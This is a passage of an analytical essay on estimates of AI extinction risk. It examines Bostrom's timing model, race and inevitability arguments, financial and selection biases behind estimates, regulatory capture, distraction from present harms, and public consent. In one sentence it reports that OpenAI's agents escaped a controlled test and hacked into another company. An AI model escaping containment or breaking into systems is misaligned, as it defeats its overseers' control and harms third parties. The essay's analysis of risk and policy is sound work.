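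Many readers objected to what Nick Bostrom left out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today, although Bostrom had argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk and future people counted. In the comments on the forum copy, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that living people also want things that a count of healthy years omits, such as their children's happiness and the world's survival. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. He thought Bostrom had already determined the answer when he chose whom to count, before he began modelling.

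Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this the correct moral view, only worth examining as part of a more complicated one. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. That is true, but it doesn't show that voters would be indifferent to extinction if everyone now alive lived well until it happened. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

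These are good reasons not to treat Bostrom's delays as advice, but they don't refute his claim that waiting has a downside. His model also shows why accelerationists have to estimate the risk. The best choice in the model is to launch immediately if the risk is 5%, and to wait about a decade if it is 50%.

### Would slowing down let someone worse win?

The manifesto warns that democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals. Applied to AI, the argument is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will take the lead and the world will be less safe or less free.

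Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire like this. Work could move to less cooperative countries or secret programmes, and a national security exemption could move it from companies to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance abruptly afterwards. All of these are plausible, and an estimate of AI risk that assumes a pause would work perfectly is no better than one that ignores the chance of a treaty.

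But how much the race should matter depends on p(doom). Who builds superintelligence matters a great deal if people can control it, and very little if they can't. Suppose an American values a controlled superintelligence at 100 if a democracy builds it and 40 if an autocracy does, and values extinction at zero. Suppose also that America will certainly win if it races, and that slowing down halves the risk of extinction but gives the autocracy a 50% chance of winning.

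At a 10% risk, racing is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and slowing down is worth 0.95 × 70 = 66.5, so America should race. At a 50% risk, racing is worth 50 and slowing down is worth 0.75 × 70 = 52.5, so it should slow down. The best choice changes at a risk of about 46%. Someone who thinks life would be nearly as good under a foreign autocracy as under a democracy would slow down at a much lower risk.

The example also assumes that America has to slow down alone. A country or company that is ahead can spend part of its lead on safety and still finish first, which Bostrom considers a relatively attractive kind of pause. He warns that such a pause may be short because the leading developers are only months apart. Two rivals could also agree to stop large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors verify that they have stopped. The race argument doesn't apply to an agreement that both sides keep,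 so the dispute is about whether they would keep it.

### What if nobody can stop it?

The e/acc manifesto claims that the engine of technology and capitalism "cannot be stopped", as Santiago Cortés reports in *E/acc rising*. The *Notes* argue that society is too complex and chaotic for anyone to control from the top, and they urge readers to follow the "will of the universe". In 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, made a similar argument without appealing to physics. They wrote that AI able to replace human workers is inevitable, and that the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

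One reader of the *Notes* compared this to a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her body to feed younger living things. A commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, calls the reasoning the naturalistic fallacy, which is inferring that something is good because it is natural. The commenter says that when critics point this out, accelerationists answer that fighting the universe is hopeless anyway. This defeatism is at odds with the movement's admiration for strength.

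Andreessen's manifesto contains a counterexample to the claim that slowing AI down is impossible. It blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power, and laments that America never built the 1,000 reactors that President Nixon wanted by 2000. If rules and public fear could hold back reactors, which also promised enormous wealth, they might hold back data centres too. The manifesto's description of slowing AI down as "a form of murder" also assumes that people can slow it down.

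The weaker claim that someone will eventually build superintelligence, and that governments can only change when and how, is more believable. But most proposals to slow AI down are about the date and the precautions. An estimate would be useful even if governments couldn't change the date, just as people in a hurricane's path want to know how likely it is to hit them even though nobody can stop it.

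Believing that superintelligence is inevitable should also raise many people's p(doom). In the earlier example, Priya's would rise from 9.9% to 90%, because she was mainly counting on nobody building one by 2050.

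## Do money and careers bias the estimates?

Many of the people who quote or mock a p(doom) earn their living from AI, from studying its dangers or from criticising those who do. Tim Tyler saw a problem with this soon after he began using the term. In 2010 he wrote on LessWrong that he thought organisations for preventing doom are founded by the people with the highest estimates. In his account, such an organisation then tries to grow, as any organisation does, and its staff have a reason to promote a high number because donors give more when they think the danger is greater. Tyler accepted that such a group might still help to save the world, but he didn't trust its estimate.

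Tyler put the income of the institute he had in mind at only about $200,000 a year. But he predicted a "festival of fear-mongering marketing", in which organisations would each try to convince consumers that their AI was safer than their rivals'. Sixteen years later, critics accused Anthropic of something similar as it prepared to sell shares worth more than $80 billion.

### Who gains from which number?

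An AI company can profit from warning that its product could end the world, because the warning implies that the product is powerful, which attracts customers and investors. Critics call this "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as hyping products as so good that they're bad. In April 2026, Sam Altman accused Anthropic, which competes with his company for the same customers, of "fear-based marketing", according to Axios.

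Warnings can also be bad for business. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in August the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for feeding public hostility to AI, which has stiffened opposition to new data centres. Amodei replied that the public's distrust of companies and governments goes back decades. He added that actually curing cancer would win people back and "a glitzy marketing campaign" would not (quoted in Willison, 2026). Baker and Altman could both be right, if warnings impress corporate customers but frighten people living near planned data centres. Anthropic's sales, at least, hadn't suffered. By August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025.

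People who own shares in AI companies, or sell things to them, mostly gain from low estimates, which help to keep regulators away. Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, called the fears a "distraction", according to *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* (Tom's Hardware). He also said that if the laboratories couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". In Field's survey, industry workers agreed most strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated. They averaged 3.57 on the five-point scale, against 1.57 for safety researchers, although fewer than 20 of them answered. Money might explain the difference, but people who fear a technology also tend not to take jobs building it.

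People can also build careers on scepticism. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, and Gary Marcus has spent years telling audiences that the industry exaggerates. They would lose face if they announced that the doomers had been right, just as Yudkowsky and Soares would if they announced the opposite.

Some people have interests on both sides. For example, nobody could infer Jonas Vollmer's p(doom) from his investments. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how a race to build superintelligence could go badly wrong, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast describes him as a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Anthropic.

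### Were Anthropic's warnings fear marketing?

Axios reported that many people saw Evan Hubinger's September post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. A sincere believer and a cynical marketer might write the same post, so telling them apart requires evidence of something that only one of them would be likely to say or do.

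Part of Hubinger's post makes poor advertising. He said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and Fortune (2026) reports that he didn't think it was clearly on track to get one. A marketer would want readers to believe that Anthropic's AI was powerful and that Anthropic knew how to control it. The company's official response was much closer to that message. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, its spokesperson spoke of "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and pointed to its safety tests and its policy on when to slow down.

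The worry is also much older than the product. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that more capable machines were bringing a catastrophe of machine dominance nearer. Hubinger published work in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, on how a trained system might come to pursue goals its makers never intended, so the company's marketers can't have invented his fear. But fear could attract money even before there was anything to sell. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, is also a major donor to research on existential risk.

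Private remarks would be better evidence, because people rarely advertise in private. In his resignation thread, printed in Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, Jacob Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose careful words in public to sound reasonable, but express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe. But he released no messages or recordings, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised him for offering no proof or specific examples. One older private record concerning OpenAI is an email that Altman sent Elon Musk in May 2015, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He had concluded that almost certainly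 no one could, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

A company that makes sacrifices because of its warnings probably means them, but AI companies' record on this is mixed. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that slower AI development might benefit the world, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. This proposal requires no sacrifice from Anthropic until the others accept it. The same is true of an open letter in July, in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. According to Fortune, the signatories include Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

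Coxon's warning, and Hubinger's support for it, put the share sale at some risk. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that Anthropic had to pause the sale until someone had investigated the claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. OpenAI ruled out a share sale of its own in 2026, and Altman cited safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* estimates that OpenAI would have raised at least $60 billion, but adds that the company may have been planning to wait anyway.

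Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was over limits on how the military could use its models. Platformer describes an ultimatum from the Pentagon to drop those limits. Anthropic was still fighting the government over them in November. The dispute shows that the company will risk losing business for a principle, but the principle had nothing to do with extinction.

Resignations are more persuasive, because the person who resigns gives something up. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, quotes him as saying that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, though his thread attacked that company too. Fortune counts his departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from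 the leading laboratories since 2023. Some of the earlier ones are weaker evidence, because researchers who left Google over safety had presumably waited until they owned their shares, as Mills points out. Coxon may have gained fame by resigning, but he was probably not promoting Anthropic, since he gave up shares in it when it was about to be worth over a trillion dollars.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to give people buying its shares, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that every company has to tell investors what could go wrong, and its lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers. Still, no other company in modern history had given such extreme warnings. Lawyers also have more reason than marketers to include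 the prospectus's admission that Anthropic's success depends on building the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

Anthropic went ahead with its share offering on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026). These figures are weak evidence of whether the buyers believed the warning, because an investor who accepted Hubinger's 10% and expected the shares to be worthless after a catastrophe should have valued them only about a tenth lower. The share price also leaves out nearly all of the harm, since most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are not shareholders.

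The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 80 researchers, executives and academics, including Max Tegmark and Judea Pearl, called the company reckless. They complained that it warns about losing control of self-improving AI while trying to be the first to build it (UA.News, *Over 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic IPO*). They also accused it of weakening its own safety commitments and, according to Combs (2026) in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, of retreating on its promises about regulation.

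Coxon, who had no reason to flatter Anthropic's leaders, explained this behaviour by writing that people there understand the stakes well, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they therefore have to get there first. If he is right, the behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that the leaders disbelieve their own warnings. But anyone who owns shares in the company has a financial reason to believe that it must get there first. Money may have influenced Hubinger's 10% less than it influenced his colleagues' conclusion that a 10% risk is a reason to build advanced AI themselves.

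### Who joins, who leaves and who never applies

The people who give estimates are not a random sample, even if they are all sincere. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and then work with colleagues who reinforce that belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably think it might do terrible harm. Worried people may also be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment to the cause within the AI safety community.

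This kind of selection can be very strong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 computer science graduates think the risk is high, and that 30% of those 100 go into AI safety, compared with 1% of the other 900. The field then has 30 recruits who think the risk is high and nine who don't. That is about 77% of recruits, compared with 10% of all the graduates, even though no one has changed their mind.

The argument fits safety researchers better than forecasters. The superforecasters in the XPT had a median of only 0.38%, which would be surprising if worry drew people into forecasting. Social pressure can also lower estimates, as when Hinton reduces his out of respect for less worried colleagues.

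Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's technology policy research centre, CITP, studied how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge. Their 2024 paper covers web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says that many members had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and had read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. When the study began in 2022, the community was fairly small but very well funded by philanthropic foundations and technology billionaires. Its members posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work.

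*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) infers from the study that the field risks a "monoculture", in which people in a close network rely on trust and reputation and come to share the same blind spots. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that AI safety researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

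Ahmed also thinks the community's money makes its views look more widely held than they are. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says philanthropic funding places journalists in major newsrooms, and about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. A newspaper reader could easily conclude from this prominence that more researchers share the community's views than actually do.

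None of this tests whether the community's beliefs are true, since a close-knit group with rich donors can also be right. The FTX Future Fund, whose grants were the starting point for Ahmed's study, even paid for dissent through its prize competition. (The judging never had much chance to influence the fund, which collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it in November 2022.)

Selection works in the opposite direction at AI companies, because people who think AI may kill everyone have a strong reason not to help build it. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for the work and 300 of them put the risk above 10%. If half of those 300 resign or never apply, only 150 of the remaining 850 possible employees, or 18%, put the risk that high. A survey of the companies' staff would then understate concern among people who know the technology well. We can count people who resign publicly, as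 Coxon did, but not those who never applied.

The effect probably differs between companies. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because of concerns about safety, so it has tended to attract worried people, especially in its early years. Samuel Marks observed that concern rises with seniority. Senior staff may have seen something alarming, or many of them may have joined early because they were already alarmed.

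People who aren't worried leave too. In 2025, three employees of the forecasting group Epoch AI left to found the start-up Mechanize. On the Effective Altruism Forum, casebash responded that such groups should be more careful about whom they hire, but accepted that employing people with a range of views helps to counter bias. If forecasting groups turned away applicants who might later join the AI boom, the groups' average p(doom) would probably rise without new evidence about AI.

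### How much should a motive count?

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is high, which is odds of 1 to 4. A researcher with nothing to gain then warns that it is high. If such a researcher is four times as likely to give that warning when the risk is high as when it is low, the odds become 4 to 4, and the listener's belief should rise to 50%.

Now suppose the warning comes from someone whose salary depends on donors being worried. This person has an 80% chance of giving it if the risk is high and a 60% chance if the risk is low. The warning multiplies the listener's odds that the risk is high by only 0.8/0.6, from 1:4 to 1:3, so the listener's belief rises from 20% to 25%.

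If the person would give the warning whether or not AI is dangerous, the listener should stay at 20%, because the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. People are mistaken if they reason that AI must be safe because Anthropic profits from fear, or treat Huang's reassurances as a sign of danger because he sells chips.

A biased witness is most informative when speaking against their own interest. The safety researcher in the second example has a 20% chance of saying the risk is low if it is actually high, and a 40% chance if it is actually low. If the researcher does say the risk is low, the listener's probability that it is high should fall from 20% to 11%, a larger change in odds than the researcher's warning would have produced.

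If three people with the same motive had each studied the question separately, their warnings would raise the listener's belief from 20% to 37%. If all three had read the same books and were repeating one another, the second and third warnings would add nothing, and the listener's belief would rise only to 25%. Ahmed's study matters more here than any claim about greed, because a close-knit community can produce hundreds of sincere warnings that should count as only a few.

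An estimator's motives matter less when he gives his reasons. Joseph Carlsmith worked for a foundation that funds AI safety research when he wrote his report on power-seeking AI. That doesn't make any of his six steps false, and readers can check the multiplication, though they have to take some of his judgement on trust. The superforecasters, who didn't work for the foundation, were more worried than he was about how hard alignment would be, so there is no sign that his job raised that estimate. But his estimate that a disaster would grow until nearly all of humanity lost power was eight times theirs, so a reader who suspects him of bias has most reason to check his argument for that step.

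## Who gains power from the way the risk is described?

Anyone who persuades a government that extinction is the main danger from AI influences which laws it writes, which companies those laws burden and whose complaints it hears first. Critics who agree on little else have objected to this influence. Some AI ethics researchers think talk of extinction shields AI companies from scrutiny, while some investors think it shields the largest companies from competition. Others object that a few people, whatever their motives, are choosing risks for everyone.

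### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published a reply by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They objected that the letter dwelt on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They also worried that people who picture an AI as a being with its own plans may blame the machine instead of the company that built it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that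 some of us don't have".

Gebru and Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The paper traces the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics and argues that people building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. That history might explain why some people want AGI, but it can't show whether AGI would be dangerous. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers stop trying to build AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety. People with a p(doom) of 95% would also welcome an end to attempts to build AGI.

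Attention to extinction is a distraction only if the danger is remote. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the danger is remote, because none of its preconditions, such as AI systems strategically working against their makers, had appeared in 60 years. That evidence weakened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. The philosopher Huw Price asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks, and about the connections between them.

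*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether reading about existential risk draws people's attention away from present harms. The experiments ran in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Everyone then rated possible effects of AI.

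The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
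| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. The exception is a fall in May in worry about the impact of immediate harm, which just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The June experiment, partly meant to replicate that result, found a slight rise instead. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because people rated one statement about each kind of harm in May and several in June. Their simple average is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point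 scale. Hoes and Gilardi's title therefore claims slightly more than their data support, but a large effect on individual readers looks unlikely.

Polls taken after the alarm of September 2026 show the same pattern. In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and only 33% that it would cause human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

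Participants in an experiment can give every harm a high rating, but parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) counted $196 million in grants from Open Philanthropy alone for work on potential risks from AI. To know whether that money came at the expense of research on biased algorithms, we would have to know whether the donors would otherwise have funded that research or something unrelated, such as malaria nets.

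The best evidence of distraction in lawmaking concerns OpenAI. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in 2023 OpenAI called for AI regulation while lobbying the European Union to weaken its planned rules. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute pointed out that OpenAI always limited its appeals, for example to rules for AGI or for models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. If this was a tactic, it had limited success, because the law that the EU passed in 2024 covers present uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, as well as the most capable models.

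### Do warnings help large companies shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen accused AI companies of attempting it. He used an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists campaigned for out of conviction and bootleggers got rich from. He likened some AI executives to the bootleggers, saying they hope for a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from competition by start-ups and open models that anyone can download. A few months later Yann LeCun, whose employer Meta was releasing such models, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

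David Sacks made this charge against Anthropic while he was the White House's adviser on AI. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his remarks. In May 2025 he called loss of control a legitimate worry, but said people were hyping such concerns "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposed body that would test models before their release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue driving licences in the US. He said Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind the proposal.

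Amodei answered in October 2025 that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*. This only partly meets the charge, because start-ups that train their own models are competitors rather than customers, and Anthropic could profit from having fewer of them. His better argument, in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), is that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Sacks replied that wealthy industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want.

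The companies' lobbying record fits neither story neatly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although they could have afforded to comply more easily than almost anyone. Anthropic asked for a weaker version, then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and endorsed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that requires large developers to publish safety plans. That same year, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws.

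SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic supported exempting smaller firms. If complying cost $20 million a year, that would be 40% of revenue for a start-up earning $50 million, 4% for a company at the threshold, and 0.03% for Anthropic, at its August 2026 annual rate of $65 billion. Because the exemption spares the firms that these costs would hurt most, SB 53 would do little to help large companies drive out small rivals.

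Other rules could exclude open models even if nobody intended them to. A company that runs its model on its own computers can shut it down, but a developer who has published a model can't shut down other people's copies. A law requiring every developer to be able to shut down its models would therefore effectively ban powerful open models. Whether that is a reasonable precaution or an unjustified advantage for companies with closed models depends on how dangerous the open models are.

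Commercial interests are sometimes visible in disputes that don't depend on the probability of extinction. In July 2026, Sacks attacked efforts to label Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft. He said this would put a "dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he pointed out that American companies such as Cursor had built on a Chinese model.

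Companies and investors have also spent heavily to prevent strict rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It wants one national framework in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta set up its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

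Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised by then. The AI industry's richest members are paying to defeat politicians who propose regulation, so it is unlikely that warnings are a plot by the whole industry to obtain it. The accusation is more plausible against Anthropic alone, but the AI companies funding the other side are also trying to choose their own rules.

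### Who decided which risks count?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at institutes that study existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote *Democratising Risk*. They call their own field elitist, meaning that its members influence decisions but don't resemble a random sample of the people affected. Most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

Cremer and Kemp's more important complaint is about how the risk is defined. Nick Bostrom's influential early work counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, nuclear extinction and a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology are both existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

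The choice of definition can reverse the apparent effect of a policy. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a 15% chance that humanity gives up advanced technology for good and lives contentedly. The risk is 5% if only extinction counts and 20% under Bostrom's definition. A ban that cut the chance of extinction to 1% but stopped technological progress forever would lower the risk to 1% if only extinction counts, but raise it to 100% under Bostrom's definition.

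Cremer and Kemp suspected that such values explained why the field preferred research on safe AI to stopping AI. That criticism is out of date, since Yudkowsky, Soares and Tegmark now all want to halt or ban work on superintelligence. But Cremer and Kemp's warning about emergency powers still applies. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons, and they think fear of extinction could justify similar concentrations of power. As an example, they cite Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance to catch anyone building a technology that could end civilisation.

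They want researchers to study the chance of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, and to submit policy proposals to citizens' assemblies. They also argue that democracy would improve the estimates, because groups that think in varied ways can outperform groups of similar experts. The XPT gives this only limited support. Pooling forecasts helped, but members of the public were much less accurate than experts or superforecasters. Assemblies are better suited to deciding how much risk to accept than to estimating it.

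Cremer described the paper's reception in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending donors. Several funders replied in the comments that they would not hold the paper against anyone, and one offered money for more criticism. Other readers thought the paper made too many claims without enough argument. One complained that it never explained how a democracy could represent future generations, who will bear many of the consequences but have no vote. Voters also rarely support spending on dangers they haven't heard of, so the first researchers to study AI risk might never have started if they had needed a majority's approval.

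### Does stating the risk obtain anyone's consent?

Hubinger gave his 10% as a personal estimate, but suppose a laboratory adopted it and kept developing AI. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 10% chance of killing them has informed the patient, but the patient consents only by agreeing when they could have refused. People outside an AI laboratory cannot refuse, since cancelling a subscription doesn't reduce their risk.

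Passengers and patients also bear risks that engineers and drug companies control. Saeri and colleagues point out that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability protect passengers and patients, and that comparable protections for AI barely exist. AI companies have made voluntary commitments instead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results, with no democratic authorisation.

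A laboratory might answer that other companies would create the danger anyway. If its departure would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.5%, it is responsible for half a percentage point, which is still about 41 million expected deaths. But if less careful rivals would take over and raise the risk, the laboratory makes people safer by staying. Anthropic's leaders believe something like the second case about their company, but they decide for themselves which case applies.

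In September 2026, Sacks challenged Amodei, saying "If you can't control it, then don't do it," according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Taken literally, this means any laboratory that believed Hubinger's figure would have to stop. But Sacks opposes a general pause because he expects China to race ahead. He suggested that Amodei could let someone else run the company, which wouldn't give the public any more say.

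An elected government can accept risks on its citizens' behalf, so when President Trump urges companies to keep developing AI, that is a form of authorisation. But Americans make up about 4% of the people at risk, and most of them seem to disagree with him. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 67% disapprove of how Trump has handled AI and 64% think it is developing too fast.

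How much people want to restrict AI development depends on the options pollsters offer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Americans four choices about the pace of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A Politico poll the same month found that 48% supported a pause and 31% supported continuing, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Support for safety rules is broader. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require companies to meet independent standards even if that slowed AI down.

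*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% of 933 Australians surveyed in 2025 would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Someone who expected AI to end all deaths, and who cared only about people alive today, should oppose that delay, because ten years would be worth waiting only if it removed about seven percentage points of extinction risk. Most respondents evidently expect less from AI or care about other things too.

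Half of the Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Up to half might therefore accept that risk, yet 94% said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about one in 30 million per flight. These answers are hard to reconcile, and people may have no settled view about such small probabilities, as the graduates' answers in the XPT survey showed. Still, little in the Australian survey suggests that a majority would accept a 10% risk.

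Polls can't replace a decision by people with the authority to make one. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found in June 2026 that 27% of American voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

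### What a motive or a vote can't settle

In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, gases then used in refrigerators, announced its support for international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes. Governments agreed on limits the following year in the Montreal Protocol. DuPont's interest in the rules gave people a reason to read its proposals carefully, but CFCs were damaging the ozone layer regardless of who sold the replacements, and scientists could measure the damage.

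We can study which AI companies would profit from a licensing law, and a legislature can decide that its citizens should face no more than a 1% risk. Neither the study nor the decision would show whether the risk was above or below 1%.
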